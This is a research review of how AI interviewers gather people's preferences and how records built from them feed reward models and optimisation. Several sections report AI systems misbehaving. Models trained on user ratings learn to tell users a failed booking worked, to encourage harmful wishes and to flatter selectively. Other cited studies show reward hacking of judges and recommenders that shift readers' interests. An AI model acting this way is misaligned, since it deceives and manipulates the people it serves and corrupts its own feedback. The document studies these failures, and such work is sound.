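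Spoken and typed interviews produce different records even when the questions are the same. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI interviewer by voice, by text or in whichever way they preferred. Spoken interviews averaged 609 words and typed ones 300. Typed answers became steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange, so a preference that comes up late in a typed interview may get only a few words.

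The format also affects who finishes. People assigned to voice dropped out most often, and most people who had a choice picked text. Wuttke and colleagues could analyse only 571 of the interviews, partly because they could not match about a quarter of the participants' records to their survey answers. A company that offers only voice interviews would learn mainly from people who are happy to talk aloud to a computer.

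Participants said the interview captured their views much better than the standard survey did. But they all took the survey after the interview, so the study can't show whether the interview changed their survey answers. Austin and colleagues' result on immigration makes this a real possibility.

The choice of model also matters. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study, Wuttke and colleagues tried it with the prompt they had developed for GPT-4o. The interviews lost focus and became much too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o. If a service upgrades its interviewing model halfway through a project, the upgrade alone could change people's answers.

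A model that interviews poorly can miss information. Zhang and colleagues prompted their interviewer to ask one question at a time, but it asked more than one in 28.7% of the turns in which it asked any. Students often answered the first question and forgot the rest. The interviewer asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns. In one session, it ended the conversation while the student was still engaged.

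The interviewer also sometimes took a side. After one student described how companies might use AI to train staff, it said this "could definitely speed up learning processes", then asked about the drawbacks. When the student listed some, it agreed with those too. An undecided student might reasonably have taken the interviewer's approval as a hint, and a later summary could present the resulting opinion as entirely the student's own. Still, this wasn't an attempt to persuade anyone, and no student described it as disruptive.

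### Telling reflection from distortion

Suppose Maya starts the interview wanting match reports and ends it wanting coaching articles. The questions may have reminded her that she has been taking lessons and would like to improve. Or the model may have asked about coaching four times and match reports once. The recorded preference is the same in both cases, and if preferences partly form during questioning, as Slovic argues, there may be no preference from before the interview to compare it with.

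Even a conversation meant to help people think for themselves can push them in one direction. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers prompted the model to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending a decision or advocating any value. A fourth group read a fixed text that the same models had helped write.

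The researchers measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Because they had a score from before the conversation, they could subtract any change that also appeared in the group that only read:

$$\text{shift} = (\text{chat}_2 - \text{chat}_1) - (\text{read}_2 - \text{read}_1)$$

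Here "chat" and "read" are the groups' average scores, and the numbers refer to the first and second dilemmas. If the chat group rose by 0.3 and the reading group fell by 0.1, the shift would be 0.4. The actual shifts towards personal values were 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shifts had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone answered without AI.

Every conversation opened with a set message asking the model what was worth weighing, so unlike a usual interviewer, the model supplied considerations as well as questions. An interviewer that only asks questions would probably have less influence, but its questions would still determine which subjects come up. If it also writes the record immediately afterwards, it captures people's answers when the effect is strongest.

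If an interview shifts someone's answers for only a few minutes, those answers are a poor basis for a record that will guide a system for months. But a lasting shift isn't necessarily a sign of reflection, because the effects of persuasion can last too. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Nobody had instructed or trained the interviewers in the other studies to steer people, and an interviewer with a reason to do so would be more worrying.

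Asking people whether the model seemed fair also doesn't establish whether it changed their answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of the model did not predict how far their values had moved. Repeating the interview with a different company's model isn't enough either, because the models may share a bias. All three models moved participants' values in much the same direction.

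A better test would compare the interview with other ways of thinking through the question, such as writing alone or talking to a person. If Maya arrives at coaching articles with every method, the interview has probably helped her work out a view she would stand by. If she arrives there only when the model keeps bringing up coaching, the model has probably given her the idea. Researchers could check this by randomly varying which subject the interviewer raises first, or how often it returns to each one.

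Researchers could also compare how well the records from before and after the interview predict people's choices. Those choices would have to be made weeks later, without the model present. Li and colleagues' participants judged the test items straight after the interview, so even a temporary shift could have affected both the record and the choices used to check it, making the predictions look better than they were.

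Such studies need many more people than most interview experiments have had. A simple comparison would need about 480 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one on immigration. Measuring everyone before and after the interview would reduce that number and reveal people who moved in opposite directions. Repeating the same questions might encourage people to stick to their first answers, but Rahman and colleagues avoided this by splitting a 57-item questionnaire into three comparable parts, so that nobody saw the same item twice. A news service could similarly have Maya choose among one set of articles before the interview and a matched set afterwards.

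## How much of the record comes from the model?

Even if an interview doesn't change Maya's preferences, the record can contain preferences she doesn't have. A model chooses the topics, and models may also summarise her answers, sort them into categories, predict her answers to questions nobody asked her, and stand in for her in tests. At any of these steps, a model can fill a gap with a guess about what a reader like her would want. The guess is recorded with her own statements, and the recommender treats them alike.

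### Choosing topics and shortening answers

If the interviewing model never asks about length and Maya doesn't bring it up, the record will contain nothing about it and the recommender will use its default. The person who told Handa and colleagues that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda" was objecting to this kind of control over what gets discussed.

The size of the error is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what Maya cares about. The closest evidence comes from the test with simulated investors. OPEN, using features chosen by a language model, recommended much worse portfolios than GUIDE did using measured features, though the difference in features may not explain the whole gap.

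Li and colleagues asked participants how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they hadn't considered. Participants gave higher ratings when the topic was email addresses or stolen bread than when it was news. The ratings don't show whether a question reminded people of something they already cared about or gave them the idea.

Summaries seem to lose little, since Park and colleagues' agents predicted survey answers almost as well from bullet points as from the full interview. But this test can miss invented details, which make the predictions worse only if they bear on one of the survey questions. The extraction model described earlier, which wrote more wrong entries than correct ones, is better evidence of how much a model can add. A model that summarises many people at once can also misjudge how common each reason was.

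### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Researchers with thousands of interviews usually code them, which means attaching labels such as "religious aspiration" to each answer so that they can count how often each label appears. When a model does the coding, its random mistakes will mostly even out in a large sample, but mistakes that fall more heavily on one group can produce a false finding.

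Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) tested this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, using 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts. Interviewers had asked parents about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared their coding on 19 labels with that of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2. Each model received a definition of the label and four worked examples, and had to explain its reasoning before deciding whether the label applied.

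ChatGPT made the same decision as the sociologists 90.9% of the time, but most labels apply to few answers, so a model that never used them would also score well. The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its labels that are right. A model that finds half of the true cases and applies labels correctly a third of the time scores 0.40. ChatGPT averaged 0.41, while small models that the researchers trained on the sociologists' labels averaged 0.54.

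ChatGPT also overused most labels, some far more than others. Secular aspirations, such as living with dignity, were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding and about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

For many labels, the language models' errors varied with characteristics of the parents, such as refugee status, gender and education. The small trained models showed this problem for only one label in 19. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child. ChatGPT's labels showed the opposite difference, but it was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this.

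A model that recognises statements less reliably in one group than another can reverse a finding. Suppose 30% of refugees and 20% of hosts express low ambitions, and the model recognises 60% of the refugees' statements but 95% of the hosts'. The measured rates will be 18% for refugees and 19% for hosts. Interviewing twice as many people would not correct this error, but it would make the result look more certain.

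These models are old, and they worked from machine translations into English. Austin and colleagues' more recent labels were much more reliable. But errors can be rare and still be unevenly distributed, and developers can't count on respondents to catch them because people tend to accept wrong codes.

### Guessing what nobody asked

A five-minute interview leaves most of Maya's preferences unrecorded, so a developer may use a model to infer the rest from the information it has about her. Many studies of personalisation also use a model to judge, from a description of someone, which of two replies that person would prefer.

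Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared such judges' answers with the real people's. They also asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and looked separately at the cases rated above 80. The table shows the results for GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the cases | Correct overall | Share of cases above the threshold | Correct above the threshold |
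|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in Reddit posts | 94.6% | 46% | 94% |
| Chatbot replies (PRISM) | 72.8% | 12% | 90% |
| Opinion surveys | 63.5% | 16% | 80% |
| Reactions to distressing news | 59.1% | 1% | Too few to tell |

The average is 72.5%, but the Reddit cases inflate it because one option obviously matches the description, as when someone who enjoys the outdoors must choose between hiking and watching films. Without the Reddit cases, the average is 65%.

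Letting GPT-4 abstain when its confidence was low made its remaining judgements much more reliable, but left more than four fifths of the PRISM and survey cases undecided. This only works if a model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, but GPT-3.5 was right about 57% of the time on the survey questions whether its confidence was high or low. Offering a "tie" option didn't help, because the models rarely chose it.

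The descriptions were part of the problem, because it is hard to guess what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. When Dong and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same descriptions for 300 survey questions, the majority answer of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

A judge can also be right about people it knows almost nothing about. When Dong and colleagues cut the description to the person's religion alone, the number of survey answers GPT-4 predicted confidently fell from 480 to 10, as it should have. On PRISM, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right in 88% of those cases. One reply was often simply better than the other, so GPT-4 could predict the choice without knowing the person.

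Park and colleagues measured this more directly by adding a generic agent with no information about anyone. Agents that knew only a participant's demographics and politics matched the generic agent's answer 75% of the time and the participant's 61% of the time. Always picking the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so these agents' predictions reflected very little about the individual. Agents given the participant's interview and survey answers matched the generic agent 64% of the time and the participant 73%, which shows that a rich record moves the model away from its default.

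A small average error can also result from larger errors that cancel out. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) used language models to fill in missing answers from a survey of 946 Floridians about Hurricane Milton. Their best method had an average error of −0.12 points, compared with −0.63 for a standard statistical method. But predictions that were too high for some groups offset predictions that were too low for others. The models consistently gave estimates that were too low for people with at least two of four disadvantages: low income, minority status, rented housing and health difficulties.

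### Simulated users

Developers often test an interviewer on simulated users before they try it on people. Li and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have led them to the same conclusions as real participants by comparing how well each method of questioning did with the two groups. GPT-4 played the simulated users, who were readers with short biographies, moral reasoners with a philosophy ("You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics") and email users with an exact formal rule.

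The methods that worked better with simulated users generally also worked better with people on news and email, but not on stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that a single line about someone's ethics can't capture how people reason about moral questions. Even the news and email results are limited, because they compare only a handful of methods. They show that simulated users can help a developer choose between interviewers, but not that a simulated Maya would answer as the real Maya does.

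Simulated people also tend to give respectable answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten questions from a US election survey as 5,441 invented respondents. They measured the direction of the error with a signed gap:

$$D = \frac{S(\text{simulated}) - S(\text{human})}{Z}$$

$S$ is the average answer, scored so that higher values are more socially desirable, and $Z$ is the range of the scale. For questions without an ordered scale, $S$ is the share who pick the socially desirable option and $Z$ is 1. If 60% of people and 80% of simulated respondents wanted more spending on health insurance, $D$ would be 0.2.

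Over the nine questions with a clear direction, the average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. The 70B model's figure is low partly because its errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out. For example, it favoured gay marriage less often than real respondents did. The socially desirable answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so some of the gap may come from a political lean rather than a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

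Using more neutral wording that asked what "this respondent" would think reduced the average gap size by 0.065 for Llama 8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1 mini, but increased it by 0.043 for Llama 70B. Only the Llama 8B result was clear enough to suggest that the change would carry over to other questions. Assuring the models that no answer was wrong increased GPT-4.1 mini's gap by 0.065. An interviewer that does well with such respondents may do worse with readers who prefer celebrity news to local government news.

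A simulated user may also lack a human weakness that the test ought to reveal. People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, but in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that models answering in English lean towards "no". When he reworded two-option questions about legal texts as yes-or-no questions, the five models he tested gave answers equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often. When he asked whether the models *disagreed* with a statement, four of the five still said "no" more often, although "no" now meant that they agreed. Answers in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. These models were not playing people, so a simulated Maya might behave differently, but a developer shouldn't assume that she would go along with a leading question as readily as the real one.

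### Values that a reward model starts with

Developers usually start from an existing language model when they train a reward model on preference records. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how each reward model ranked possible answers. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship).

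The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

The underlying language models differed in this way before any preference training. Christian and colleagues showed this using the link between rewards and log-probabilities that DPO relies on. They treated Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma, then worked out which rewards would have caused the change. "Love" was among the two lowest-scoring words in all 21 pairs of models they compared, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17.

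They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, though that team's method deliberately preserves much of the original language model.

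One-word answers are a narrow test, but small datasets are a problem for anyone who trains on interviews. If 1,000 readers made 15 comparisons each, the news service would have 15,000 comparisons. Few of them would bear on freedom or love, so training would probably do little to change how the reward model scores either. The service could have a model expand the records into 100,000 labels, but those labels would also reflect the labelling model's preferences.

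### Swapping the records

A simple experiment can separate what a record contributes from what the model would have guessed anyway. The developer has the model predict each reader's held-out choices with the reader's own record, with no record, and with somebody else's. The figures in this table are invented:

| Record given to the model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| The reader's own | 73% |
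| A random reader's | 58% |
| A similar reader's | 70% |

The model gets 64% right from readers' general preferences alone. Adding the reader's own record raises this by 9 points, but adding a similar reader's record, such as another tennis fan's, raises it by 6. Only 3 points therefore depend on having the right person's record.

The model does worse with a random reader's record than with no record, because the random record misleads it. If the developer compared the reader's own record only with a random one, the 15-point gap would make the reader's record look far more valuable than it is.

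*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a real system that uses each user's past articles to help sort news articles into categories. Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random user's, a gap of 10.1 points. But a model trained without histories reached 77.1%, so the user's own history added only 2.3 points. The past articles' category labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap between own and random histories. Most of the gap therefore reflected differences in topic rather than other differences between users.

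The measured benefit of a record also depends on how the developer removes it. When Romanova and colleagues hid the record from a model that had trained with it, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, about twice the true benefit, because the model had never learned to work without one. A developer who fine-tunes a system on records therefore needs to compare it with a model trained without them. If the system is only given the record in its prompt, the developer can leave the record out.

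The test should also include new users. For users in the training data, the model scored 3.2 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's. For new users, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The model may have partly learned to recognise the users it had trained on.

Other researchers have used swaps to check personalised judges. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the reply written without a user profile 62.5% of the time. When they saw the user's profile, that share fell to 54.8%. A scrambled profile removed 57% of this shift, which suggests most of the shift came from matching the profile to the user. The remaining 43%, about three points, appeared even with the wrong profile.

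*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for judges that learn from a person's own past judgements. With one example per person, these judges did hardly any better than judges given other people's examples, but their advantage grew with the number of examples. They did better for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. If a person's record contains real information about them, the advantage should grow as the record gets longer, as it did here.

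The test is stricter when the substitute is closer to the user's own record. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a user's records with other people's records of similar content, and *Selection, Not Salience* (2026) compares each reader with the person whose topics are nearest to theirs.

The swap also exposes anything the interviewing model writes into everyone's record. If every record contains the line "prefers well-sourced news", the swapped record contains it too, so the line can't give the reader's own record an advantage. A guess specific to Maya is harder to detect. If the model infers from her tennis lessons that she wants coaching articles, and she does choose them, her record scores better because of a preference she may never have stated.

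Developers can run the same check on generated labels. Suppose the labelling model picks the same digest in nine out of ten pairs whether it reads Maya's record, a neighbour's or none. Those labels may still teach the digest model to write well, but they contain little information about Maya.

### Keeping guesses apart from answers

The most obvious remedy is to show respondents their records. Only Maya knows whether she dislikes match reports or just didn't mention them. But people often approve inaccurate versions of their own views, so a single "Is this right?" won't catch many errors. Listing what she said separately from what the model inferred, and asking about each inference, would help. She can more easily reject "probably dislikes match reports" if the page marks it as a guess.

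Quotations make that separation possible. A developer can check an entry that quotes the words it is based on, and a missing quotation is a reason to ask another question. The record should also include the interviewer's question, because respondents sometimes repeat a phrase the model supplied. A model's own explanation is no substitute for a quotation. Ashwin and colleagues' models produced an explanation for every label they assigned, including the wrong ones.

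Reporting uncertainty lets the downstream system rely on confident predictions and leave the rest undecided. Developers first have to check that confidence against real answers, and should do so for each group of respondents. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting errors by subgroup as standard practice. These checks require some reliable human labels, and Ashwin and colleagues argue that anyone who has them might do better to train a small model on them than to use a language model for the coding.

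Developers can also interview with one model and train a different one, so that the same assumptions don't enter the record twice. This works only if the two models' assumptions differ. Christian and colleagues found that Qwen-based reward models favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, so a service that interviewed with Gemma and trained on Qwen would have much the same leaning at both stages. A developer would have to measure both models' leanings before relying on one to offset the other.

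## What happens when a system is optimised for the record?

Once the news service uses Maya's record as a target, the system searches many possible digests for the one that scores highest. A digest can score highest because Maya would love it or because the record is wrong about it. Prediction tests mostly use ordinary options, so a good result is only weak evidence that the record is accurate for the extreme options a search finds.

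### The winner's score is partly luck

In the simplest case, the record's errors are random. Suppose the service scores 100 digests. Their true values to Maya follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the record adds an independent error with the same distribution. Ranking by the record would put three out of four random pairs in the right order, which is respectable by the standards of the tests described so far.

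The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, which makes the top score about 3.5. To find what that digest is really worth, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero, the expected true value $X$ of an option with score $s$ and error $Z$ is

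$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winning digest is therefore worth about 1.8. The other half of its score is luck.

| Digests to choose from | Average top score | True value of the winner | True value of the best digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A longer search makes the score more misleading but still gives Maya a better digest. If all errors were like this, over-optimisation would waste effort without doing harm. But Gao and colleagues found that true scores eventually fell in their experiments, so they conclude that some errors must be of another kind.

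### An error with a pattern

Suppose the interviewing model asked about coaching four times and about match reports once, so the record overvalues every digest that leads with coaching by one point. Random errors vary from digest to digest, but this one is tied to a recognisable feature, so a model can learn to produce that feature every time.

The ideal model in DPO's derivation multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an undeserved point of reward multiplies the odds of a coaching digest by $e^{1/\beta}$. Say that 10% of the original model's digests lead with coaching, and that Maya likes them no more and no less than the others:

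| Penalty $\beta$ | Digests that lead with coaching after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. If a share $p$ of the original outputs has some trait, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among outputs with and without the trait, and $Z$ is the average over all outputs. The exponential gives the highest rewards far more weight than the rest. A trait can therefore spread even if it lowers the average reward, as long as a few outputs that have it score extremely well. A developer who compares only average scores could miss this.

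Shapira and colleagues apply the result to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong. There is evidence that human feedback contains the bias this requires. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern in three datasets. Preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human feedback therefore doesn't favour flattery in every case, but strong optimisation can turn a small bias in some cases into a habit.

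Training can also push a system beyond what the record covers. Maya's labelled pairs might set 80-word digests against 300-word ones, with the shorter one winning every time. A reward model could learn from them that shorter is always better, and none of the pairs would show that a five-word digest is useless. Gao and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a reward model learns to favour longer answers, and think errors like this one explain most of the decline in true scores.

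### How far the score can be trusted

Measuring the decline with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large reward model in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one. When they picked the best of $n$ replies, the true gain followed

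$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's (the square root of the KL divergence), and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at $d = a/b$, so a system that goes twice as far as it should ends up no better than it started. They fitted the curve with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

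Under reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fits DPO and similar methods.

Small datasets make the problem worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain that any method can get from $M$ comparisons:

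$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true values, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of possible replies that suit a given request. Even if every reply suited the request, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only 38%. The formula also implies that a developer with little data should allow little divergence, because divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ can't produce a real gain and may just let the system exploit errors.

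Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the best achievable gain grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a model's scores as the truth. Neither study includes the gap between what people told an interviewer and what they wanted, which would be an additional source of error.

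### Choosing better comparisons

One possible remedy for scarce data is to ask for the most informative comparisons. This worked for OPEN's interviews, but in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from a version of it for fine-tuning.

Oh and colleagues trained four small language models with an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps writing new replies and a judge labels pairs of them. Some runs used random pairs, while others used active selection, which picked the requests where the model was least certain and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. They measured how often each trained model beat its starting point and how its accuracy changed on seven standard tests of general ability.

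| Model, judge and task | Selection | Win rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5, instructions | Random | 54.7% | +0.09 |
| | Active | 49.0% | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa, harmlessness | Random | 97.9% | −5.33 |
| | Active | 96.7% | −2.07 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa, harmlessness | Random | 78.9% | −12.35 |
| | Active | 97.4% | −0.39 |

Active selection took 20 times as long per round, and with GPT-5 as judge it did worse than random pairs. Its main advantage was in fragile runs such as Gemma's, where some runs with random pairs collapsed but those with active selection didn't. Even that advantage was unreliable, since on the instruction task with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

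More worryingly, win rates rose while the models got worse. After training against DeBERTa, one model answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. In another run, which used a reward model for safety, Gemma's average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero, yet its win rate still passed 70%. The empty replies may have scored well because they can't offend anyone.

These results don't contradict OPEN's, because OPEN learned one reader's weights, whereas Oh and colleagues taught models a general standard from thousands of labels. They also tested only one selection method, on models of up to seven billion parameters, with AI judges instead of people. Still, the benefit of well-chosen questions may not carry over when a developer moves from interviewing to fine-tuning.

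### When the interviewer learns from agreement

So far, Maya's preferences have stayed the same while the system exploited errors in the record. They may change if the service also trains the interviewing model. STaR-GATE trained its questioner on simulated users with fixed personas, but a service with real readers might reward its interviewer whenever a reader's later choices match the record.

The interviewer can then succeed by learning more about Maya or by making her easier to predict. Suppose she picks coaching over match reports 60% of the time. A record that lists coaching as her preference is right 60% of the time. If leading questions push her to pick coaching 90% of the time, the same record is right 90% of the time, though the interviewer has learned nothing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever questions came before high scores. Interviews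 can also shift answers slightly even when nobody has trained the interviewer to shift them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a minimal test for this behaviour. A program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Programs with ordinary training almost never exploited this. Many did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favours learners that have made their own later predictions easier, even if each learner optimises only for the current round.

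They then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see tend to leave. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing readers' interests. The researchers built this drift in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase the drift but doesn't show whether real readers drift this way.

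*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a system might accept a lower reward at first in order to change someone. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees gives the system a reward of −100, and each later one gives +100. The total is zero after two rounds and +100 after three, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, summed over three or more rounds, will convert him.

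If the system is held to Bob's original preferences but the interview takes place after he has become a believer, the system will keep him one, even if he starts to have doubts. Planning over shorter periods removes some but not all incentives to influence people, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of Bob would accept it over having no system, and in this example the system does nothing.

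### What models learn from pleased users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested these incentives on a language model. They repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
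|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with extreme views |

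The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of its advice, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a further therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. A preference record could supply the same kind of detail. If Maya's record included the fact that she tends to trust the assistant's judgement, a model trained on ratings might learn to exploit that trust.

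The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the ratings in the advice setting were unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who rate this way would be enough to cause the problem, and the 2% result supports this.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens if a model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

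The original model told 34% of the posters at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Each 10-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. The model could still tell posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it had become more willing to side with both. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong gave posters almost no protection. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked, compared with 13 for those who didn't.

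When the training users stated what they wanted, the model behaved as Williams and colleagues had observed. It sided with validation-seeking users at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. Recording a user's wish for reassurance may therefore protect other users at that user's expense.

Something similar has happened in a real product. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for people's well-being, points out that OpenAI had to roll back updates that made its models too flattering.

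### Limits and uncertainty penalties

The usual way to limit optimisation is to penalise divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty, much like stopping training early, prevented some of the decline but didn't raise the best true score at a given distance from that model. They warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Ackermann and colleagues got more from a different limit, gradient regularisation. It steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the model causes a large change in score, on the theory that many false high scores sit on such peaks. In one experiment, a model learned to solve school maths problems with a small language model as judge:

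| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| No limit | 1.9% |
| Divergence penalty | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% |

Without a limit, models in these experiments learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour errors that are broad and flat. An interview that overvalued all coaching articles by the same amount might produce such an error, so I wouldn't rely on this safeguard to correct a biased record.

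An uncertainty penalty lowers an option's score when the record leaves that score uncertain. The penalty is easy to calculate with OPEN's group of imaginary readers. If they give one digest an average of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another an average of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.5 and 1.3, so the service would send the second digest. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which cautious scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced over-optimisation, though one found that the problem was not eliminated. Because the penalty depends on disagreement, it does not correct errors that all the readers or models share. This happens if no imaginary reader has a weight for length, or if all the reward models inherited the same bias from one base model.

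### New choices and repeat interviews

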